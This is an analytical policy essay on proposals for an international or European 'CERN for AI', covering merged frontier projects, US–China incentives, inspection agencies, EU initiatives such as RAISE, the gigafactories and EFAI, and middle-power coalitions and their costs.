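Brundage accepts that a joint project would probably speed up AI progress in the third step of the plan. No company has most of the relevant computing power, and companies often surprise one another with new results, which suggests that each knows things the others don't. If four companies of equal size merged, they could put up to four times as much computing power into one model and combine their techniques.

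The argument for merging anyway is that a project with a clear lead would have time to fix safety problems. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and finds a safety problem that takes six months to fix. Stopping to fix it would leave the company four months behind, which is a strong reason not to stop. A merged project that was eighteen months ahead could stop for the same six months and still lead by a year. This would work only if the project's managers used the lead to be careful and nobody outside caught up by stealing its work. A member government might also press for the products sooner. Brundage would limit theft by dividing the secrets so that no single employee knew them all, but worries that dividing them too much would make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

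The Frontier AI Collaborative could speed up the spread of dangerous AI even if it never reached the frontier. Ho and colleagues note that a system that could protect against harmful AI would probably be a highly capable general-purpose model, so it would also be among the most dangerous if it leaked. They suggest excluding states likely to use it for non-peaceful purposes. The restriction makes sense, but it would make the Collaborative more exclusive and less of a public service.

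The stronger objection to the merger is that it would concentrate power. Brundage agrees that a badly designed project could make matters worse, and proposes keeping the machines in one project while sharing control of them widely. The public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves and decide how much risk to accept, for example whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is worth the next level of capability. The most serious decisions would need approval from a wide range of parties, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. Moving the weights out of the data centre would take a visible series of decisions by many people.

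Brundage cites CERN as proof that many countries can control one facility, but the precedent is weaker than it looks. A state that took over CERN would gain an accelerator and attract unwelcome attention. Brundage estimates that the merged project would have AI that could beat any human organisation at any well-defined task on a computer. Breaking the rules would therefore bring far greater gains, and the people who enforced them might by then depend on the project. The same applies to the single project under a treaty, which Finke thinks could become powerful relative to any one of the states that created it.

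An institute that only did safety research, or only lent computing time to universities, would raise none of these fears, but it would not slow the companies down either.

### Would the United States and China join?

Belfield considers a joint frontier project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". CERN, ITER and the International Space Station all brought adversaries together, but their work had little military value compared with frontier AI. The risk of someone stealing the joint project's model would also be very high.

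In the relative-gains model, whether the United States and China would both join depends on the project's design. Suppose that if the race goes on, the United States can expect a benefit of 8 from frontier AI and China 5, and that a merged project would give each of them 10. The United States would gain 2 by merging and China would gain 5. In Grieco's formula, where *k* is a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, the deal is worth 2 − 3*k* to the United States. It would therefore refuse if *k* were above two-thirds, which is easy to imagine between these two countries. A safety laboratory worth 1 to each would give them equal gains, so both could join at any *k*.

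Proponents of a merger would say that this calculation leaves out the main reason to merge, which is the danger of the race. Suppose both governments believe that the race carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 50, and that a merged project would remove the danger. Each then gains another 5 by merging. The deal is now worth 7 − 3*k* to the United States, which would join unless *k* was above 2.3. Whether governments would merge therefore depends mainly on how dangerous they think the race is. Finke assumes that states ready to negotiate limits on AI would fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Ho and colleagues observe that perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, so they expect only a few governments to start a safety laboratory.

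Brundage wants the United States to lead the merger, with allies and the main chip-making countries joining early, and thinks the partners cannot postpone the question of China for long. He hopes openness about the project would show China that it is not a weapon and that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe. But the plan for staying ahead of China if it doesn't join relies on taking in ideas from around the world and releasing only some of them, which Chinese officials would notice. The partners might be open about their goals and safety record while keeping their methods secret, but a rival would then have to take the most important part on trust.

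Belfield proposes an alternative without worldwide membership, in which the American government, its allies and private companies would build frontier AI together, roughly as the United States and its partners developed the F-35 fighter. Belfield compares this allied project with a private and a national one, and ranks it first on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. The United States would probably consult its partners but make the decisions itself, so they would not have equal votes as CERN's members do. Belfield thinks the project could still reassure China better than a purely American one, because it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to keep a surprise attack secret. After the Fable 5 order, the partners would be wise to ask for written guarantees of access.

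Another problem with a single project under a treaty is that, if limits on AI can end only when a particular state joins the project, that state can keep everyone else under the limits by staying out. Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing the limits and rates this one high on verifiability, because everybody can see whether the project exists. It rates only medium on accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether the danger has fallen, and low on both national sovereignty and precedent. Finke would instead have the treaty run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for easing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it, and any state could leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Scher and colleagues, who made the original proposal, believe their treaty would work technically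 if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

### Should inspectors come first?

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously think a CERN for AI is a distraction. They argue that governments already know enough to ban the riskiest practices but lack a way to enforce a ban. In their view, the politically realistic kind of institute, a new public laboratory that tries to catch up with the companies, would not change what the companies do. Merging all the leading companies might, but governments that could agree to do that could also agree to restrain them, which would be simpler. These critics want governments to set red lines first, then create an inspection body like the IAEA, and consider joint research later.

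Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same three tasks as the IAEA, which sets standards for nuclear material, inspects sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Its inspectors could begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later they could send coded challenges to chips in data centres, where a late answer would suggest that somebody is using the chip for an undeclared training run. Eventually they could visit the data centres. Belfield thinks AI is easier to police than nuclear technology in one respect, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

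Critics of the comparison say that software is intangible and that governments do not agree about the danger of AI, whereas they agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Belfield answers that giant data centres are tangible even if finished models are not, and that testing models will produce the evidence on which governments could agree. The first answer holds only as long as dangerous models need giant data centres. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, in four years a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take the equivalent of about 100, and inspectors would have far more buildings to visit.

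Past cases do not clearly support either order. In the nuclear case, inspectors came before the strictest red line. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. In the ozone case, governments were too unsure of the science to accept specific limits in the Vienna Convention of 1985, so they committed to studying the problem first and agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke points out that AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did, and therefore wants the limits in force while the research is under way.

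Inspection also depends on research, because an inspector who gets into a data centre has to know which tests reveal a dangerous model and how to run them without learning the company's secrets. In turn, an agency with legal powers could give a safety laboratory access to models whose owners would rather refuse. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, puts research first, unlike the inspection camp, and criticises a US Senate roadmap for putting regulation in support of innovation ahead of research on AI risk.

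The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a version that links research more closely to inspection. A CERN for AI would run all frontier training in one facility and share the finished models under the supervision of an inspection agency. Only countries that accepted verifiable rules could import large numbers of AI chips. The supervision would address part of the worry about concentrated power, provided the inspectors did not report to the project's managers. The IAEA faces a milder form of this risk because it both promotes and polices nuclear energy.

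The case for starting with inspections is strong against a multibillion-euro catch-up laboratory whose backers present it as a safety measure, but much weaker against a modest safety laboratory, which would cost far less and would not take diplomats' time away from a treaty. Its staff could start work on the tests inspectors would need while governments were still arguing about whom to admit.

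## What has Europe built so far?

While others debated a worldwide institute, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European "CERN for AI". She made the promise in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). By December 2026 the EU had a small network of research grants, a tender for up to seven giant data centres, and a newly announced non-profit laboratory that had no director yet. The Commission has compared both the grants and the data centres to CERN.

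### A €30–35 billion blueprint

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued for a much larger institute. In its first report, published under its earlier name (the International Center for Future Generations), it argued that Europe could not rely on foreign companies, or on regulation alone, to make advanced AI safe.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then set out how the think tank's institute would operate. Its mission would be to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up uses of AI that benefit society. Some researchers would study how models reach their answers and how to make models reliable. Others would turn the best methods into large systems, apply them to neglected problems or design hardware. At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, because managers would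 otherwise drift towards quick results. The institute would take big risks, on the reasoning that it could justify its cost even if only about 10% of its programmes met their goals.

Much of the design comes from ARPA, the American military research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would choose a problem and pay outside teams to work on it. The institute's own staff would do the work that needed secrecy or constant contact between researchers.

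The think tank estimates that the institute would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That leaves €5–10 billion for everything else, or roughly €1.7–3.3 billion a year. The EU, member governments and companies would provide most of the money up front, and the institute could earn more by licensing models and renting out spare computing power. The institute would soon need another large sum because AI chips last about four years on average. CERN's most expensive assets age much more slowly, and it has used the same tunnel for two successive accelerators since 1989.

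Petropoulos and colleagues propose a Joint Undertaking instead of a treaty like CERN's. The EU can create such a body under Article 187 of its existing treaty to run research with governments and companies. It can take public and private money, sell products and set its own terms of employment. Countries outside the EU can join. Under the plan, Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members, and there would be tiers of membership to protect sensitive work.

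Their main reason for avoiding a treaty was speed. EuroHPC, the EU's existing Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas CERN's convention entered into force nearly five years after de Broglie's message. But EuroHPC also shows how hiring can go wrong. It adopted restrictive employment rules that the law did not require, and EU auditors found that it had reached only 36 staff in 2023.

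### RAISE, an institute without a building

The Commission's first research body, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), was much smaller. The Commission launched it in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 to keep von der Leyen's promise. RAISE is a virtual institute that links existing laboratories and computers. According to Science|Business (2025), its core is €107 million in grants from Horizon Europe, including €30 million for AI models in fields such as materials science and climate change and €32 million for automating laboratories. CERN's member states contribute more than ten times that €107 million every year.

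Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, argued that a distributed institute could give "a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw" and a humanities scholar in Rome the same access to powerful AI. Officials also thought Europe had a better chance in AI for science than in a late attempt to catch up on language models. They believed the United States and China had no dedicated strategy for AI in science.

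There is a good technical argument for this design. Biologists can use a computer remotely, whereas particle physicists need a particular accelerator for their experiments. Even CERN sends its collision data to computing centres around the world for analysis. If the aim is to help scientists use AI, moving them all to one city would cost a great deal and might separate them from their microscopes and patients.

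RAISE is weaker in its size and pace. Most of its grants fall under Horizon Europe's programme for 2026 and 2027, and Science|Business reported that projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. RAISE was therefore still largely a set of grant competitions in late 2026, and the Commission planned to expand it only under the research programme that begins in 2028. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning researcher at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, pointed out that some Horizon projects still running had fixed their plans before ChatGPT existed and could not easily change them. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said she wanted to let scientists change direction mid-project.

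Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual review of the AI industry, attended three sessions on RAISE and said afterwards that he still had no idea what it was "in concrete terms". University associations were friendlier, but they too wanted far more money after the pilot.

A month earlier, the Centre for Future Generations had raised a related problem in *The RAISE trilemma*. The think tank described three things that RAISE could become, and warned that an institute that tried to be all three would probably do none of them well. First, it could supply academics with computing power, which would help research but might mostly benefit foreign companies, since Europe has few of its own to use the results. Second, it could develop risky inventions into products, as Germany's innovation agency SPRIN-D does. That requires managers who can start and stop projects quickly, but RAISE would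 probably need at least 14 member states to agree on important decisions. Third, it could be a frontier laboratory with its own staff, who would have to work closely together on large training runs.

This criticism of RAISE is fair, though the think tank's own blueprint also combines outside research programmes, an in-house laboratory and work on products. The blueprint's budget is about 280 times as large, which makes the combination more plausible. With €107 million, RAISE would struggle to fund even the first option if it had to buy the computing power itself.

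### Up to seven gigafactories

The EU has committed far more to data centres. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). These are large computing centres for training AI models. She described the partnership as "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025). In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said the EU wanted the gigafactories to repeat CERN's success in bringing the world's best minds together.

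The EU first planned four AI gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each. By the time the tender opened on 30 July 2026, the plan had changed to up to seven sites of varying size. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* that the project would receive up to €10 billion in EU and national funding and was expected to attract at least €20 billion in private investment. Start-ups, industrial companies, universities and public authorities would have access to the sites. Bids closed on 12 November, and the Commission expected to choose the winners in early 2027.

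ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the EU's maximum payment to each project, which national governments must match. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, citing Politico, gives the number of chips. Together they imply these totals:

| | Each smaller project (up to four) | Each larger project (up to three) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
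| AI chips | 25,000–75,000 | 40,000–100,000 | 220,000–600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| EU and national money, both phases | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |

By July, the Commission had found only the first €1 billion. It expected the other €4 billion to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which governments were still negotiating, so the EU's whole share of the second phase was uncertain. The Commission planned to take some of the money from other research by moving €600 million from Horizon Europe to the gigafactories, more than five times what it gave RAISE.

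Members of the European Parliament and people in the industry asked whether AI companies would want this much computing power, and whether the sites would make Europe more dependent on American chips. A senior Commission official replied to the first question that demand had already saturated the existing machines. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports that an earlier call for interest drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. This gives the official's claim some support, but the proposals expressed interest in a subsidy and were not orders for computing time. On dependence, the official conceded that American suppliers such as Nvidia were everywhere and hoped that others could contribute to later upgrades.

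The expected total of more than €30 billion is close to what the think tank wanted for its whole institute. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, is running the tender with the participating states. Europe has therefore adopted something like the blueprint's data-centre budget and legal form without creating the institute. Companies will lead the projects, and nobody has given the seven sites a common research programme or scientific staff. In October 2025 the think tank expected member states and businesses to control at least 83% of the computing time, leaving the EU at most 17% for programmes such as RAISE. But 17% of the smallest planned total would still be about 37,000 chips, which would be very useful for academic research if the EU reserved them for it.

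### Open models and a deal at CERN

The Commission has also paid for a model directly. In June 2026 it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build EUROPA, an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that will cover all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). Businesses, researchers and public bodies will be able to use it freely, which will make it more of a scientific commons than the gigafactories, although a company leads the project and it has no permanent laboratory.

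In October 2026, CERN and the French AI company Mistral agreed to work on a model that could help physicists with their research. The agreement brings a company's AI into CERN but does not extend CERN's form of governance to AI. CERN's duty to publish does not oblige Mistral to open the rest of its technology.

### The European Future AI Initiative

In late 2025 France, Germany and the Commission were preparing something closer to the think tank's third option. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes their plan to launch the world's best-funded non-profit AI laboratory in the first quarter of 2026. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the organisers still had not settled its funding, location or leadership.

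On 2 December 2026, seven EU states announced a project with much the same purpose, which probably grew out of that plan. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the Commission's support. The Élysée's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), presents it as a way to advance "sovereign" European AI research by combining public computing capacity with private investment. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

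According to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, the states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal body through which EU countries can run a digital project together. Each state will reserve time on public computers, and the consortium will pool it. The consortium will own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. Companies can therefore contribute to the laboratory without owning it.

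An advisory committee will help choose the director, the first research topics and the rules for allocating public computing time. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf, who directs a Max Planck institute in Germany, and Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich. Its researchers and entrepreneurs serve in a personal capacity, like the physicists Auger gathered to plan CERN.

EFAI's founders want to fund research that is too expensive for a university team and too far from the market for many investors. One example is a model of the physical world that predicts the results of an action, such as whether a stack of boxes will fall if a robot pulls one out. Researchers would also work on new ways for machines to learn, on simulation and on tools for scientific discovery. This makes more sense for a late entrant than building another chatbot, because no company is so far ahead in all of these areas that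 a newcomer could add nothing. The research is closer to military use than particle physics is, because a model that helps a robot move boxes could also help a drone fly through a building.

### One billion euros and 11,400 chips

The French presidency values the resources for EFAI's first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged about €800 million of this over five years, or about €160 million a year. They include the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. The Polish newspaper Super Express attributes the whole €800 million to these two companies, but Libnanews lists them only as two of the founding partners.

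The pledge includes money, computing time and help from engineers, and the partners have not disclosed how much is cash. If half were cash, the laboratory would get €80 million a year from companies for salaries and other costs. The think tank's blueprint allows at least €1.7 billion a year for everything except data centres.

The seven states are also considering a contribution of 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models. They would provide this for five years but have not yet committed to it. A year has 8,760 hours, so the offer is equivalent to

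100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running day and night. That is less than half the number planned for the smallest gigafactory. A university group would find it enormous, but it would not be enough to match the leading AI companies, whose spending is in another class.

How the states deliver the hours matters as much as the total. A team that needs 20,000 chips at the same time for three months would use about 44 million hours, well within the yearly allowance. But if each of the seven countries offered an equal share of its own machines throughout the year, no site would have more than about 1,600 chips available at once, and the team could not run its experiment in one place. The states have not said which machines they will use or how they will divide the contribution. The gigafactories will not solve this at first, because even a consortium that signs its contract in early 2027 will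 have up to 18 months to start operating. EFAI will have to begin on Europe's existing public computers and share them with their current users.

AMD's role complicates the claim to sovereignty. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), von der Leyen said at the Paris meeting that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. AMD is subject to American export law, so the US government could restrict what it supplies. A laboratory that relied on AMD's remote computing time could lose access in a day, as users of Fable 5 did, but it could at least keep using any chips it owned.

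The founders want both open science and new companies, but they have not chosen licences for the laboratory's findings, models or weights. If its researchers built a model that predicts how new materials behave, they could publish the weights under a free licence. Any university or company could then use them, but a start-up founded by the same researchers would have no exclusive product to sell. An exclusive licence would make the start-up more attractive to investors, but everyone else would have to wait or pay. The laboratory could instead publish the general method and license a finished product, which would often satisfy both investors and other users. Until the founders choose, it is unclear whether EFAI meets two of the six tests for a scientific commons, those on publication and ownership.

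### Has the Commission misused CERN's name?

In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens accuse the Commission of using the name of a popular idea, a CERN for AI, for something else. They lead CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories that has campaigned for a real CERN for AI. They were writing about the gigafactories and RAISE, before the launch of EFAI.

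They credit CERN's success to six features: a treaty, independence from companies and individual governments, a council with both scientists and officials, stable long-term funding, a single location, and a flow of researchers who return home with new skills. The table uses some of these and adds the duty to publish.

| | Treaty | Single site | Lasting budget | Members outside the EU | Duty to publish |
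|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Yes | Yes | Yearly contributions by formula | Yes | Yes |
| Think tank's plan | No; EU Joint Undertaking | One main hub for staff, several for computing | Costed for three years | Britain, Switzerland and Canada from the start | Partial; some models only under licence |
| RAISE | No; EU grants | No | No; pilot grants | Groups in countries associated with Horizon Europe | Papers must be free to read |
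| Gigafactories | No; EU tender | No; up to seven projects | No; most EU money awaits the next budget | Sites in EU countries | None announced |
| EFAI | No; EU consortium and non-profit company | Undecided | No; five-year pledges | None yet, but open to more states | Open-science aim; licences undecided |

Hoos and Irgens are right to object to the name "CERN for AI". Politicians can reasonably borrow one part of the CERN model, but the name suggests that Europe has already created a permanent scientific institution. RAISE and the gigafactories have neither a treaty nor a single site, and the gigafactories depend on private investors for most of their money.

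The paper's account of CERN's history is less reliable. It presents CERN as part of an effort to master atomic technology and secure European sovereignty, but CERN's founders deliberately excluded reactors. The paper also leaves the duty to publish out of its six features, so an institute could have all six and still keep its models secret. A CERN for AI whose main purpose was technological sovereignty would have a strong reason to keep them secret.

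EFAI comes closer than RAISE to what the critics called for, a coalition of states committed to a research centre. Seven states have now begun to form such a coalition. EFAI still falls short of the critics' standard on private money and permanence. The pledges last five years, less time than CERN's founders needed to build their first large accelerator.

The Commission's case for a distributed design is convincing for RAISE, whose users mostly need access to tools, but much less so for EFAI, whose researchers will have to train large models together. Although they could use computers in several countries, a team that talks every day usually finds mistakes faster than seven national groups that meet monthly. EFAI could put most of its staff in one city and leave the chips where electricity is cheap, which is roughly how the think tank would arrange its institute.

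A treaty would take longer, but EFAI's members could start without one. CERN's founders began work under a provisional agreement before the permanent convention took effect. The seven states could likewise have the consortium run the laboratory while they negotiate a treaty, which would make the budget and publication rule harder for a later government to abandon.

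## Could middle powers build a frontier model together?

The European Future AI Initiative will be too small to match the leading AI companies. A more ambitious idea is for middle powers to jointly build and own a model as good as the best American ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which 29 researchers published through the University of Oxford in November 2025, argues in detail that they could. The researchers include the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Holger Hoos, who later accused the European Commission of misusing CERN's name.

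### Dependency or weakness

According to the blueprint, about 75% of AI computing power is in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the EU. A country without frontier models can buy access to foreign ones, but then the supplier or its government can copy sensitive data, hold back the best models or cut off service, as users of Fable 5 found seven months later. The blueprint calls this dependency. If the country instead limits its use of foreign AI, it risks falling behind in industry, science and defence, which the blueprint calls weakness.

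The proposal is to pool computing power, talent and data. Computing power is the hardest of these to obtain. By the count the blueprint uses, the six G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The plan therefore relies heavily on machines that Europe has yet to build. It was based on having five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028.

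According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from countries other than the United States and China, or work in one. This count is generous, because it would include someone who left France twenty years ago and has worked in California since. It shows how many researchers a joint project could try to "call home", but gives little evidence of how many would come.

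Data is probably the easiest of the three, since most of what developers train on is public. The main expense is paying experts to label and correct examples, such as doctors who grade a model's diagnoses, and members could share that cost.

Members would run a few core sites and contribute money, chips, data or staff. They would share the right to use the results, and appointed managers would make the daily decisions. The blueprint also proposes that the project specialise in reliability, on the grounds that hospitals, banks and governments need it and cannot yet buy it.

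### A company with national branches

In the late 1960s European governments decided that their separate aircraft makers could not compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany created Airbus, and Britain and Spain joined later. Governments financed it and promised early orders. Each country specialised, with Britain making the wings and Spain the tail sections.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" on the same pattern. Each country would put forward one organisation, such as France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere or the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The organisations would jointly train base models and sell access to them under one brand. Each would then adapt the models to its own languages and run them in its own data centres, much as national airlines fly planes that other companies built.

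Tan and colleagues reject the "CERN for AI" proposals, along with Europe's existing research consortia, because such bodies have the wrong incentives for making a product and little access to capital. But their own evidence suggests that being a company with a product is not enough, since Mistral is one and its chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in mid-2025.

They would start with ten people from two laboratories, who would use three months and about $150,000 of computing time to build a first product on existing open models. They want no permanent national quotas for the work, which rules out fair return in its usual form, and they want a plan for closing the company if it misses its milestones.

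### Training together without moving the data

A third project, Project Tapestry, has already started work. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as its chief science adviser. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a cycle in which each partner trains a copy of a shared base model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. A central team merges these changes into the base model and sends out the improved version. Partners can also make versions they own outright.

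Christopher Nguyen, the chief architect, calls the aim "anti-capture" in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026). He wants both the architecture and the contracts to prevent partners from losing what they have built if someone else changes business strategy.

In September the partners published results from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The sites trained shared models without moving any training data. When they merged their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. The partners also tried to give models a local culture by training them on local material. This changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change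 how it behaved in ordinary use.

These tests were small, and the partners deserve credit for publishing the failures. The finding about merging matters for any joint project. Sites need fast connections to merge often, and merging less often produces a worse model, so spreading the chips across many countries to please each government reduces performance. Tapestry plans a small model of its own by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale attempt no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find the money and the chips.

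### A shared cost that keeps coming back

All three proposals depend on the difference between training a model and running it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the blueprint on the OECD's website, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, while printing costs rise with the number of readers.

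The blueprint projects that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. Ten countries sharing one run would pay $660 million each, instead of spending a total of $66 billion on separate runs. Each would still need its own chips to run the model for its own people.

Physicists share a collider for the same reason, but a collider lasts much longer than AI chips. The Large Hadron Collider cost $4.75 billion to build, or about $260 million for each of the 18 years since it started up, and CERN plans to run it into the 2040s. The blueprint's projected hardware cost for a leading AI cluster in 2028 is $20.6 billion. If the chips last four years, replacing them costs about $5.2 billion a year, about 20 times the collider's annual figure.

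That would only keep the cluster the same size. The blueprint assumes that the cost of the leading cluster grows 1.9-fold each year. If that growth continued from 2028 to 2032, which it may not, the members would need a cluster costing about $270 billion to return to the frontier. Models also become outdated quickly. Tan and colleagues suggest that a public AI utility might write off its investments over two or three years.

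Because chips come in modules, members can start with existing supercomputers and add capacity as budgets allow. But a joint AI project is easier to leave than CERN, because a state that quits could keep the data centre on its own soil. The hardware also needs renewing every few years, which would give each finance ministry regular opportunities to reconsider taking part.

### From $20 billion to $500 billion

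In June 2026, just after the United States cut off Fable 5, Anton Leicht estimated that the whole undertaking would cost much more, about $500 billion over four years. For comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of up to $725 billion for 2026 alone, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

| Source | What it covers | Amount | Main assumption |
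|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, November 2025 | One leading training run, without staff | $0.5 billion in 2025, $6.6 billion in 2028 | Cost grows 2.4-fold a year |
| Blueprint, November 2025 | Hardware for one leading cluster | $3 billion in 2025, $20.6 billion in 2028 | Cost grows 1.9-fold a year |
| Leicht, June 2026 | A frontier developer for four years | $500 billion | About 3 million chips, similar to one big American lab's planned expansion |
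| CERN, 2026 | Members' contributions for one year | 1.232 billion Swiss francs | Set by formula |
| Business Standard, April 2026 | Four US firms' capital spending for one year | Up to $725 billion | Company forecasts |

Chips and data centres account for $275–300 billion, more than half of Leicht's total. Another $80 billion would go on maintaining support among voters and host regions, through measures such as subsidised electricity, and $65 billion on staff. Leicht allows $25 billion for renting computers until the new ones are ready and $25 billion for buying existing AI companies. Energy and access to foreign coding agents add about $16 billion. Leicht admits to being no expert on chips and offers the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

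The two sources differ so much mainly because they count different costs. The blueprint prices one training run and one cluster, and notes that a leading company may pay for several of each in a year. Leicht includes the experiments that lead to a successful run and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's programming. The blueprint suggests that clever research could make up for a smaller budget, as it did for DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht replies that the famously low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run.

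Leicht's total is the better guide for a project meant to stay at the frontier. The blueprint's projections are based on past trends, and even in 2025 some insiders expected much higher costs. The blueprint cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that training runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while its own trend line gives $1.1 billion.

At $125 billion a year, Leicht's project would cost roughly 80 to 100 times what CERN's members contribute. Its 3 million chips would be five times the maximum planned for the EU's seven gigafactories. Yet it would spend only about a sixth as much per year as the four American firms planned for 2026. Amazon has since raised its own forecast to $220 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Comparing spending makes the project look smaller than it is, because much of the firms'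 computing power serves paying customers, whom a new laboratory would not have.

### Would the coalition hold?

US opposition may be a bigger problem than money. Leicht expects the US government to restrict sales of Nvidia's chips first, and then perhaps put pressure on members over trade or defence. It could also persuade members to leave one at a time. If it offered Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls, Britain might well accept. Leicht thinks the likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since they depend on American security guarantees. Members would have to commit most of their money and equipment in advance, in a form they could not take back if they left.

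Leicht proposes that the coalition protect its chip supply by threatening to stop selling chipmaking machines and materials to the United States if Washington stops selling chips to the project. American chip production depends on foreign suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. Brookings describes the same interdependence but warns against using it this way, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

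Brookings has the stronger argument. Carrying out the threat would mostly cost the countries whose companies lost the sales. The Netherlands would lose far more than Portugal, so it would have the strongest reason to make a separate deal with Washington. But Leicht's plan does need some kind of counter-threat, because the project cannot start without American chips. The blueprint also assumes continued access to those chips, but mentions this only in a note.

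Leicht does not expect any of this to happen, and presents the plan partly to show how unserious most talk of sovereign AI is. Leicht also rejects cheaper versions, because a European model that is several months behind won't protect anyone if the United States keeps its best models to itself, and Europeans can buy the American ones if it doesn't.

This leaves out short interruptions like the Fable 5 cut-off. A hospital or power company with its own slightly older model could have kept working through the cut-off with little trouble, even though that model would not be enough to win a long technological contest.

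### Pooling only some layers

Brookings proposed a narrower project in September 2026. Middle powers would share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres, testing and some datasets, and each country would control its own applications. They would focus on AI that works with machines in power grids, railways, ports and hospitals, where buyers care who operates a system and under which country's law. American firms are less established in this field than in chatbots. Chinese firms are strong in it, and China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing on price.

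A first project could build on Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it too would depend on American export policy. It does not expect its main robotics model until around 2030.

Brookings would have governments act as customers as well as funders. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed part of that spending in advance, suppliers could borrow against the orders, as Airbus did with its first aircraft. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing project that had an association to set standards but little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product. After years of meetings and pilots, Gaia-X had produced no rival to the American cloud companies.

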